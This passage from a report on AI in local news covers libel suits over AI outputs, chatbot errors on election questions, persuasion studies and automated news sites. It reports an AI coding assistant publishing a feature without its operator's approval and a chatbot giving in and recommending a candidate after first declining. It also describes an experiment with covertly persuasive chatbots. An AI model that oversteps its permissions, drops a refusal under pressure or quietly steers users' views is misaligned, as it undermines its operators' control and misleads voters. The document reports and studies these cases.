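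On September 14, 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let Keene proceed over three of the four. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Google argued that its Overviews carry a warning that they may include mistakes, but Durkin set this aside because Keene disputes that the warning appeared. Google also argued that readers could have checked the linked page. Durkin replied that a citation makes a statement look like a summary of verified facts, so many people would see no reason to check it.

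He also distinguished Walters's case because Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had plenty of reasons to doubt the result, while an ordinary person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact. Someone who opens a local news site to find out who was arrested on Friday also wants a fact.

The claim that did not go forward concerned an Overview stating that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking." In 1997 he had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs, but the conviction was later expunged. Courts generally don't treat a statement as false if its gist is true, which may explain the result.

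In October Keene filed an amended complaint, alleging that false Overviews kept appearing until late September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he counts as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. It also reports that his argument rests on Google's failure to fix the errors after he complained. The complaint demands at least $2,500,000 on its first page and at least "$250.000.000" later. A model asked to summarize it could easily report one figure and miss the other.

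Keene and Starbuck have won only the right to continue their lawsuits. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Walters also got past that stage but lost after the court reviewed the evidence.

### The Munich injunction

A court in Munich, Germany, went further, granting a preliminary injunction to two related publishing companies after AI Overviews had linked them to subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) dates the ruling to May 28, though some reports date it to June 2026. The Decoder (2026) first covered it on June 9.

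According to PPC Land's account of the court's written reasoning, the Overviews used their own wording and headings for the accusations, and some of the accusations appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source cited, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publishers. The court therefore treated the Overviews as Google's own statements. It reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made the false claims. The court also noted that Google could have checked each Overview against its sources without contacting anyone.

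Google must not repeat the claims, and each violation could cost it up to €250,000. The publishers lost on two points. On one, they objected to a statement that they sold subscriptions unethically, but the court could not find that statement in either Overview. Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS.

The ruling is a poor guide to American law. For most of the damaging factual claims, the German court expected Google to prove that they were true, and the publishers did not have to prove actual malice. Under the First Amendment, an American plaintiff suing over a matter of public concern generally has to prove both that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault.

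### The developer and the outlet

OpenAI and Google build their models, and Google also displays the results on its own pages. A local outlet would usually buy access to a model and publish the text as news, which puts it in a different legal position from either company.

In American law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who made it. If Riehl had published ChatGPT's answer as a news story, his outlet would have been an obvious defendant. It couldn't have relied on OpenAI's successful defense, because its readers would not have seen ChatGPT make things up that afternoon, as Riehl had. A disclaimer at the bottom of the page that AI can make mistakes might help a little, but it would also show that the outlet knew about the risk.

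To assess negligence, the Georgia judge asked what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. A court would presumably compare a local outlet with other news publishers, which normally have someone read an accusation before publishing it. An unsupervised site would have difficulty meeting that standard. A single editor would do better if she recorded which document she checked for each accusation, although a record showing that she approved thirty items in an hour might hurt her.

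An unsupervised site could be harder for an official to sue than a supervised one. In a case against an organization, the official has to show that the person responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. If nobody read the article before it was published, the official can't show that anyone knew it was false, and would have to argue that publishing unread accusations is reckless in itself. Courts have usually held that failing to investigate isn't enough on its own to prove actual malice, but they developed that rule for publishers who had seen the story. Adams noted that there is little case law on how the actual malice requirement applies to AI.

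Some outlets publish text that another company's model has written, as Coastside News does with Locunity's reports. Such an outlet might argue that Section 230 protects it because the text came from somebody else. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal court ruled that Section 230 protected the internet company America Online from a suit over a gossip column it paid for and displayed. The argument would be weaker if the outlet edited the text or told the model what to write about, and it wouldn't cover a print edition. If the argument succeeded, the injured person would have to sue the company that supplied the text.

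The outlet probably couldn't make the model's developer pay for a false statement. AI companies' terms of service generally tell customers to check the model's output before relying on it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers.

### Complaints and corrections

A complaint changes an outlet's legal position because the outlet then knows that a statement may be false. An ordinary article usually counts as one publication, and courts look mainly at what the publisher knew when the article appeared. If an automated system writes the same accusation again a week after the complaint, that is probably a new publication, made after the outlet was warned.

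A person who wants a false statement corrected first has to reach someone who can act on the complaint. In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyer sent Google a letter and an email on February 2, 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred him to an online form, and he filled it in. On February 10 a search still produced a similar summary, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. A school principal could easily lose her job over a false story in those three weeks.

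A small outlet could do better at little cost. It needs a contact address and someone who checks it every day and has the authority to take a story down. That person also has to correct the newsletter that carried the story and tell the system not to repeat the claim. Otherwise the model may find the outlet's old article and use it as a source. In Munich, Google argued that an update to its system had removed the false text, but the court found that the text could still reappear.

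Correcting an error quickly can also limit damages. Walters couldn't recover punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, because he hadn't asked OpenAI for a retraction. Many states have retraction laws of this kind, but some were written for newspapers and broadcasters and may not cover an automated site.

### Insurance

Defending a defamation case through trial often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which can ruin an outlet even if it wins. Many states let defendants end weak suits early, but the protection is uneven. News organizations therefore buy media liability insurance, which typically covers legal fees as well as damages. Ordinary business policies usually don't cover libel by a publisher.

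Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly interested in excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, had already issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January. These exclusions are for general business policies, but if media insurers adopted similar terms, a small automated outlet would have to pay for its own defence. An outlet should at least ask in writing whether its policy covers text that a model wrote and nobody read, because the owner might decide to hire an editor if it doesn't.

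### Leaving the names out

An outlet or a developer can avoid most of this risk by naming nobody. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 and later dropped the matter. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write his name. OpenAI had apparently blocked a handful of names, including those of other people who had complained about false statements. The filter presumably kept ChatGPT from repeating the false story about Hood, but it also kept residents of his shire from asking ChatGPT about his record on local roads, and it blocked the name of every other Brian Hood.

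Models may also decline to discuss people they have little information about. When Monperrus asked Alibaba's Qwen 3 about himself, the answer was that no widely recognized person had that name. This was accurate and much better than an invented biography, but a voter who got the same answer about a county commissioner would learn nothing. A model can also leave out a name that appears in the material it is working from, as the agent did with the officer in Hagar's Chicago test.

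Leaving out a name can make an accountability story much less useful. "A commissioner left the room before the vote" doesn't tell residents whom to ask about it, and it casts suspicion on every commissioner. Naming an official in an accurate account of a vote carries little legal risk, because the account is true, the fair report privilege normally covers it, and the official would have to prove actual malice. Accusations against private people are much riskier.

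An outlet could therefore let a model name officials whenever the minutes or the recording clearly identify them. A person would have to approve any accusation of wrongdoing and any damaging statement about a private individual. This would reduce the editor's work considerably, because most names in a council report belong to officials doing routine things. The model could still report that the wrong councillor cast the only vote against a budget.

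Legal threats are harder to handle with a rule. If the paving company's lawyer demands that an outlet remove the company owner's name, a newspaper editor can check the bid file and refuse. Someone running an automated site without a lawyer or insurance would find it easier to delete the story. A contractor with something to hide could then keep his name out of the only publication covering the county just by sending a letter.

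## Answering voters' questions about local elections

The chairman in the paving example is up for re-election in November. A resident may want to know how to vote, who is running against him and what he has done in office. Chatbots now answer the first question fairly well from official websites, though some are much better than others. They often fail to list the right candidates for an address. Only the question about the chairman's record depends on accountability reporting, and where nobody has done any, a chatbot may find little except his own account.

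Surveys differ on how many people use AI for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The wording may explain much of the gap, since someone who once read an AI summary above search results might say yes to the second survey's broader question. But even 8% of a small town's voters could decide a close council race.

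### How to vote

The office that sets a registration deadline usually publishes it, so a chatbot can answer questions about such deadlines without any journalism. But early chatbots answered voters' questions badly. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects put 26 questions that voters might ask to five models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Election officials and other experts rated the answers (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024). Most raters judged about half the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, and they rated more than a third incomplete or harmful. Meta's Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows.

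Newer models make fewer mistakes on common questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses, nearly all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. However, at least 79 of those responses were only lists of links, which had little chance of containing an error such as a wrong deadline. Google had stopped writing summaries for many election questions partway through the test.

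The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online disinformation, used a stricter standard. It counted an answer as incomplete, even if everything in it was true, when a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), ISD asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states in June 2026, in English and in Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary questions about voting, and the other five contained a false or misleading claim, for example about voting machines.

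In English, 71% of the answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% left out something important, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 89%. Meta's Muse Spark did worst with 61%, and it twice gave the date of the election as November 4, a day late. Every model did worse in Spanish, and the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. The models were much better at resisting false claims, and none endorsed more than 4% of those in the English questions.

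ISD picked states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the typical answer about other states may be better. It also asked each question only once, and it reached five of the models through their developers' programming interfaces instead of the apps that voters use.

The test closest to the election found similar problems. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports interim results from a study of seven AI products commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

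In one case, Claude gave later registration deadlines than the real ones for a Michigan congressional district, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

ChatGPT's error rate may not have risen between February and October, because the three tests used different questions and standards. None of them focused on local elections, which are probably harder for chatbots to answer questions about. For example, a school board may hold its election in April, but most of the web pages a chatbot finds are about November elections.

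### Who is on the ballot

The list of candidates depends on the voter's address and changes as people file and withdraw. For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for the midterms, using an address in every county in the country. Nearly half (48%) didn't say which congressional district the address was in. Of those that did, 22% got it wrong and listed candidates the voter couldn't vote for. So only about 41% of all the guides named the right district.

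Some guides included races that did not exist. ChatGPT listed a Senate election in Missouri, which had none that year. For an address in Wyoming, Claude named two candidates for the US Senate who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction. A voter who took that guide to the polling place would notice something was wrong, but a voter who used it to decide whether to vote might not.

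In the States United test, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. Arizona, where at least nine people were running and more were still filing, accounted for much of this, but ChatGPT and Google also often left candidates out of the races for attorney general and secretary of state. The test's error rate was still zero, because every candidate the chatbots named was real.

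Answers about council races are likely to be worse. Every congressional district has a published map and a Wikipedia page, but a town's wards may appear only in a scanned document on the clerk's website. Finn, Bell and colleagues also find that generative AI's answers about the midterms tend to skew towards national politics. A resident who asks about the biggest issue in the commissioners' race could therefore get an answer about immigration when the biggest local issue is the roads.

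Chatbots can also pick up mistakes from other automated sites. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a voter-guide site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The man who runs the site, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop," was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and has since corrected the page. An automated local outlet could easily cause the same kind of error, especially if it were the only site with a page about the race.

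Errors in a list of candidates are fairly easy to fix. A local editor can get the official list from the clerk, have a model format it, and check a dozen names by phone in a few minutes. She has to repeat the check after the withdrawal deadline.

### Official links and refusals

Developers have tried both refusing to answer election questions and sending people to official sources. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of chatbots' answers about elections, reports that Google's Gemini answered only 2% of the prompts, while ChatGPT answered most. ChatGPT also made mistakes, such as stating that no EU country has compulsory voting, when Belgium does. Gemini's refusals prevented such errors but gave voters no information.

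By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, and ChatGPT and Claude were adding a link to a trusted site below many election answers. Google told the Post that its systems check claims against trusted data. Amazon paused voter guides in its Alexa assistant after the Post showed it the errors. Jevin West of the University of Washington welcomed the links but doubted that disclaimers do much, because people who ask a chatbot mostly don't check an official site afterward.

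Chatbots don't consistently send people to official sites. In States United's tests, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about polling places, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions. Its answers about candidates almost never linked to a state election site and relied heavily on Wikipedia. In the October study, attempts to get voting information also failed more often in Spanish, with 32% ending in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

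A voter who follows a link to the right election office will usually learn when and where to vote in a school board race, and often who is running. The office won't explain how the current members have spent the district's money, because judging incumbents isn't its job.

Refusing to recommend candidates doesn't work very well either. *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but after she asked for links to progressive groups and help with strategy, it told her to vote for the incumbent mayor. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots were recommending candidates shortly before the midterms. In NPR's test, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote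 for when pushed.

Chatbots' voting recommendations can be badly skewed. Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters with parties. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). The far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Several smaller parties hardly ever came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

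The newest models may do better. But a lack of information can't explain the result, because the Dutch parties had manifestos and years of press coverage, which candidates for an American school board often don't have.

### What the incumbents have done

Chatbots can be very good at explaining a local race when the information exists. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking Claude about his ballot for California's June 2026 primary. On ten races where he was undecided, he gave Claude five As, three Bs and two Cs, with an A meaning that Claude had recommended the candidate he eventually voted for. He thought Claude's guide was better than any other he had seen, though his grades don't measure accuracy and Claude's advice had influenced his votes.

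The most useful answer was about a small property tax for a group of community colleges around Oakland. Claude reported that a state review had found the college district at high risk of insolvency in 2019 and that a civil grand jury had criticised its board in 2021. It added that a flooring company had given $75,000 to the campaign for the tax, about half the money raised, while holding contracts with the district worth about $678,000. Claude credited the information about the company to local reporting. Without that reporting, the answer would probably have described a small tax with no organised opposition.

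Voters can also give a chatbot a record to work from. David Rand, a Cornell University professor who studies AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum to a chatbot and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with the results. This is a good use of a model, including for a parent with no time to watch the forum. But a forum mostly contains what candidates say about themselves, and Rand warned that AI tends to frame candidates through the user's own views.

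Chatbots rely on local journalism even for major races. In the October study, local and regional outlets supplied 17% of all citations, compared with 10.8% from national outlets. When the researchers asked about attacks on particular candidates, the local share rose to 31%. The study covered only 63 close races for Congress and governor, which attract far more reporters than county commission races do.

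In the paving county, a chatbot would probably find the chairman's biography on the county website, his announcements about resurfaced roads and his campaign page. It might also find minutes showing that he voted to renew the contract. It wouldn't find that invoices rose while the company paved fewer miles, unless somebody had obtained the ledger and published the comparison.

No one appears to have tested how accurately chatbots describe the records of council or school board members. *Polistemics* (2026) criticises existing election tests because they mostly check whether a model can reproduce a party's position and don't separate the model's own behaviour from faults in its search results. A useful local test would give several models the same few sources, such as a press release and two sets of minutes, and score whether their answers acknowledge what is missing.

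### What chatbots do to voters' knowledge and opinions

The best evidence that chatbots inform voters comes from *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of research by Britain's AI Security Institute. In a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one for information relevant to their vote. The institute then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated how strongly they believed true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

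Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive. A voter who switches from search to a chatbot is therefore unlikely to end up worse informed about a national issue. But all four topics have been in the news for decades, so the trials don't show what happens when a chatbot's search finds only a few pages, most of them written by the incumbent.

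Chatbots can also change opinions, especially if someone sets them up to do so. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a model for about nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message the model had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. This is compatible with the institute's result, since people can learn more truths than falsehoods from a conversation that contains some of both.

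In both sets of experiments, people discussed topics that researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

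The single open conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034). If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted about 21 voters in 100 and the hidden persuasion about one, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chatbot had few chances to persuade people covertly. Even after the researchers added prompts that encouraged people to discuss economics, it never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. Users brought up jobs and the economy more often than abortion, immigration or the war in Iran, so a chatbot with a hidden view on one of those three would probably have had even fewer chances.

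This is reassuring about companies that might want to steer voters secretly, but less so about a voter who asks for advice on a school board race, because she has already started the conversation that the hidden chatbot had to wait for. Her chatbot presumably isn't trying to persuade her of anything, so a mistake would probably have a smaller effect than 21 in 100. But she may know nothing about the candidates that would make her doubt the answer.

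### When everyone gets the same mistake

Suppose 2,000 people are about to vote in a school board race that the incumbent would win 1,030 to 970. Before voting, 300 of them ask the same chatbot about her, and all 300 get the false answer that she voted to close a primary school. If one in ten of those 300 switches from her to her rival, the race is tied at 1,000 votes each.

This requires more persuasion than "one in ten" suggests, because only people who were going to vote for her can switch. If the 300 are typical, about 155 of them supported her, and nearly one in five of those supporters would have to change their minds. That is roughly the effect of the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment. With the effect of the hidden persuasion, she would have lost only one or two supporters.

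Suppose ten towns have identical races, and 300 people in each town ask a chatbot about the candidates. One chatbot tells everyone in one town the same false claim and is right in the other nine. Another gives a wrong answer to one person in ten in every town, but its mistakes vary and are equally likely to hurt either candidate. With either chatbot, one in ten people who receive a false claim switches candidates.

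| Type of error | Wrong answers across ten towns | Wrong answers in the worst-affected town | Voters who switch there | Largest possible change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same false claim to everyone in one town | 300 of 3,000 | 300 | 30 | 60 votes |
| Different errors scattered across all ten towns | 300 of 3,000 | 30 | 3 | 6 votes |

Both chatbots have a 10% error rate, so they would score the same on a test that reports only the average. But the shared error eliminates a 60-vote margin, while the scattered errors change the margin by at most six votes, and usually fewer because some switches cancel out.

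Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes. Their wording varies from one attempt to the next, and early work by MIT researchers suggests that answers also depend on who is asking (described in Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). That variation could make some errors differ between answers. But when only one web page covers a race, every answer is likely to repeat that page's mistakes. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help, since strong models tend to make the same errors and may find the same page.

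A campaign could exploit this. Strategists have already begun publishing more material online in formats that chatbots seem more likely to use, such as bullet points. Their pages are among thousands about a Senate race but might be the only ones about a water board race.

Newspapers also give all their readers the same mistakes, but a candidate can read the paper too and demand a correction before polling day. A chatbot gives its answers privately, so she may not find out about the false claim of a school closure until after the election. Catching such errors would require asking several chatbots about every local candidate, many times each, in the weeks before the vote. An editor who knew enough about the candidates to recognise a false answer could do this for one town in an afternoon.

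### What goes unsaid, and the voter with no information

Leaving something out can have the same effect as a false claim. Suppose that 30 of the 300 voters would have switched to the rival if they had known that the incumbent had approved a bad contract. The chatbot doesn't mention the contract because nobody has reported it, so they don't switch, and the incumbent keeps her 60-vote margin. The omission affects as many votes as the invented school closure, but the answer would get a perfect score on a test that checked for false statements.

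Omissions of this kind are unlikely to cancel out, because they affect everyone who asks and mostly help the incumbent. An incumbent has an official biography and a press office, or at least a clerk who posts announcements, while her mistakes tend to be in documents nobody has requested. Her challenger may have only a campaign page, or may be missing from the chatbot's list. Velez told the New York Times that chatbots probably favour candidates who speak up often in local news and online, because their views are easier to find. A quiet incumbent with an active challenger could therefore be an exception.

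The Cincinnati study suggested that losing a newspaper may also help incumbents, so a chatbot without local reporting to draw on could preserve or strengthen that advantage.

A fair assessment would also compare chatbots with what voters do now, not only with a good local paper. As Velez pointed out, most voters won't spend hours in the county clerk's office. Without help, some leave the local races blank and others choose a party or a name they recognise, which favours incumbents. A correct list of candidates and a plain explanation of what a county commissioner does would clearly help these voters. One Baltimore voter said Claude had cut his research from about 20 hours to one, and he checked some of the links before he filled in his ballot.

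Voters may mistake a thin answer for a thorough one. A California voter who filled in his ballot with Claude in under half an hour called it the most informed voting he had ever done. He had asked about a race for governor that reporters had covered for months. If he had asked about a county commissioner and received three fluent paragraphs based on the commissioner's own website, he might have felt just as confident, and he would have been less likely to ask a neighbour.

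A chatbot could reduce that risk by telling the voter that it had found no independent reporting on the commissioner's record. An automated local outlet could also send every candidate the same questions, publish the answers in full, and put them beside the official list and each incumbent's recorded votes. Most of that takes little human work. But someone would have to know that the county was paying more for fewer miles of road before they could ask the chairman why.

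## Running an automated local outlet and getting officials to respond

An automated local outlet can run on a few hundred dollars a month, but only if hardly anyone checks its articles. Two networks of AI-written local sites, Nota News and Prism News, closed in 2026 after journalists found that they had been rewriting other outlets' stories. Nobody appears to have documented a case where an article written and published by a model led an official to resign, repay money or change a vote. Most automated local outlets are less than a year old, so it is too early to conclude that their articles can't have these effects.

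The number of automated local outlets grows every month. Kennedy (2026), in *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime*, describes a sudden increase around Boston this autumn. The outlets differ mainly in how much of their content a person reads before publication.

### Who reads the text before publication

Ancestry.com co-founder Paul Allen launched Daily News in October 2026. It lets people start a paper for their town with articles AI writes from the meeting data of Citizen Portal, another of Allen's companies. In early December it had 45 publications, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Eleven carried a label saying they had no local editor yet. The other 34 had one, but editors can leave almost every decision to the software, so even these papers can publish articles that nobody has read.

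After publishing an article, Daily News uses AI to score it internally for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning. The scores don't measure whether the article is true. A low score might prompt someone to look at an unsourced article, but any false claim about a councillor would already be online.

Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney, edits the Daily News papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, which together have more than two million residents. He spends four to six hours a day on them, an average of at most two hours per city. One recent San Jose front page had articles about the weather, a pet up for adoption and a local soccer player, but none about the contracts the city presumably signed that week.

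Citizen Portal does check its drafts with software, and it accidentally published one of these checks as if it were a news story. *Internal audit of draft articles (issues identified and resolved)* (2026) lists problems a model found in the site's coverage of Wenatchee, Washington. The meeting's transcript gave two monthly costs for one contract, $11,562.98 and $1,562.88, and the model sensibly reported both. The audit also flagged allegations people had made about a charity, the Rescue Mission, whose leaders hadn't spoken at the meeting. It left both problems for city staff to resolve, although an editor could have settled them with two phone calls.

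Three months later the site did the same thing in Alabama. In Citizen Portal's *Audit of draft articles against issues checklist* (2026), the model noted that the transcript had "Tustinosa" for Tuscaloosa and that it could not identify some of the speakers. So the software can detect a fair number of its own errors, but an editor who had even glanced at either page would probably not have published it as an article.

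Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, has also replaced editors with software. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes how two agents gather the news each morning, the system selects and writes the stories, and separate AI checkers block any in which they detect a mistake. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but doesn't approve stories before they are published. He bans all crime and court reporting. This is a prudent way to avoid accusing the wrong person, but a local outlet with the same rule couldn't report that a town's treasurer had been charged with theft.

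Prism News took fewer precautions. The Israeli start-up announced its sites in May 2026 as an answer to news deserts. Straight Arrow's *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way* describes Prism's work in Gallup, New Mexico, where a century-old newspaper had closed in February. During this summer's floods, Prism reported a death that had happened in another year's flood. In July it reported that two women had been robbed and beaten at a Walmart, but the robbery had happened in 2020. About 250 people shared the article on Facebook, and the police department had to tell residents to rely on verified sources.

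Metzger, who runs Medill's census, told Straight Arrow that such errors are predictable where a model has little recent news to draw on. If so, automated outlets will make this mistake most often in the places that need them most. By mid-August Prism had closed more than 200 sites. *Prism News shuts down network* (Howard, 2026) reports that Prism had produced no original coverage and that its bylines belonged to invented people, one with the title "Dr."

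Nota News had two part-time editors for its eleven sets of counties but still published other journalists' work without credit. Poynter (2026), a news site about journalism, found more than 70 such stories, which reused the work of at least 53 journalists. One story said Utah's legislature had just passed a bill that had in fact passed two years earlier. An editor admitted that he had run local papers' articles through Nota's tools. He said the company wanted 10 to 15 stories a day, which he couldn't produce by ordinary reporting. Dulce Ramos, who worked for Nota until December 2025, produced 10 to 15 stories a week by listening to meetings and using only official sources.

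Tucson Daily Brief is more careful. Nicholas De Leon, a reporter at Consumer Reports, runs it in his spare time. For a meeting report, he checks the model's draft against the transcript, edits it and approves it. The published report names the model and the editor. A listing of county food permits carries a note that no model was involved. But nobody reads the finished morning roundup before it goes out, according to The Sam Ellis Show, whose host is an AI working under human review.

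De Leon's safeguards have failed at least once. His coding assistant published a feature about proposed school closures without his specific approval, and it included a school the district had already taken off the list. His rule about reading drafts couldn't have prevented this, because the assistant had permission to publish. He withdrew the feature, and the assistant now needs his explicit approval to change anything readers can see.

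| Outlet | Who checks the text before publication | Documented problem |
|---|---|---|
| Daily News, 11 automated editions | Apparently nobody | None known so far; Citizen Portal, which supplies the articles, has published its own audits as news |
| Daily News, 34 other editions | The editor, as much or as little as they like | None known so far |
| Redazione Zero | Other AI models | None known, but it avoids crime and courts |
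| Prism News (closed) | Nobody | Old events reported as new; invented bylines |
| Nota News (closed) | One of two part-time editors | More than 70 copied stories |
| Tucson Daily Brief | The publisher, except for the morning roundup | A school wrongly listed for closure |
| McClatchy's AI rewrites | Reporters and editors | Accusers' accounts confused |

Reporters and bloggers happened to find these problems, so an outlet with no entry may just be one that nobody has examined.

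### A chain that cut reporters and added AI

McClatchy, which owns 30 American newspapers, uses AI as a newsroom tool. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* reports that the company's "content scaling agent" is built on Anthropic's Claude. The agent mostly turns reporters' articles into summaries and other versions for different audiences. McClatchy told its Sacramento staff that this would give them more time for original reporting.

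On September 10, 2026, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications. The union originally put the share of its unionised workforce at 40% (NewsGuild-CWA, *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers*, 2026), but an Associated Press report a day later put it at about 30% (Noveck, *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*, 2026). *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. Miami lost its city hall reporter, and Tacoma lost the reporter who covered city hall and the local schools.

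AI doesn't fully explain the loss of these jobs. In an internal memo, executive Greg Farmer wrote that McClatchy had invested in local reporters for five years and that subscriber interest didn't justify it. The company also told the Idaho union that it could still afford to pay wages. A tool that rewrites articles can't do the job of Tacoma's city hall reporter, and it will have less to rewrite now that the reporter has gone. But McClatchy could have used any hours the tool saved to cover more public bodies, and it evidently chose not to.

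The AI articles may not make up for the loss commercially either. *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, What's New in Publishing's summary of Straight Arrow's reporting, describes promising traffic but weaker subscriber figures at a company trying to recover from a $34 million drop in revenue.

Reviewing the rewrites also takes work. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee published an AI version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence mixed up different accusers' experiences. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) notes that the reporters who wrote the original story had checked this version and missed the mistake. They knew the subject better than almost any editor could, while an editor in a one-person newsroom would be checking articles about meetings she hadn't attended. Union members at McClatchy's Washington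 papers reviewed dozens of AI-written lists and found errors in many, according to The Stranger.

Columbia Journalism Review describes a more promising use at Cleveland's Plain Dealer, where the editor, Chris Quinn, hired someone to turn reporters' material into stories with AI. He hoped reporters would spend more time gathering information and less time typing. Quinn was pleased with the early results, though a fair test would be how many more meetings his reporters covered and how many more documents they read.

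### What an operator has to decide

An operator who reviews articles only after publication can publish far more of them. Scroll, an Indian news site, requires human review, and one of its staff told a conference that this limits its AI output to what colleagues can check, according to Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025*. The sensible compromise is to review by risk. A permit listing that ordinary software copies from a county database can be published unread, but someone must read any accusation against a named person before it is published.

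Corrections take little effort, yet several of these outlets avoided them. De Leon put his replacement story at the same web address without mentioning the earlier version. The Bee removed its mistaken sentence without a correction, and Farmer described the change as an edit to something unclear. The Tyee (2026) reports that Surrey Speak, a largely AI-written site in British Columbia with more than 10,000 Facebook followers, published a false story about a politician and then apparently deleted it. A parent who read a false report that her child's school was closing would not learn of the error from a silent replacement. Moj Kraj, a Croatian site, corrected the day of death in an obituary, but only because a film association noticed the mistake and knew whom to contact.

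Readers and officials also need to know who is responsible for an article. At RuntimeWire, an American technology site, the founder, Ryan Merket, puts his own byline on every article because he considers every mistake his to fix. The new Colorado Crier names nobody on its contact page, according to *AI ‘newsroom’ coming to your town in Colorado?* (Hutchins, 2026). A familiar site name can also mislead readers. *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Binswanger and Comber-Wilen, 2026) describes websites that once belonged to local papers and now appear to be largely automated.

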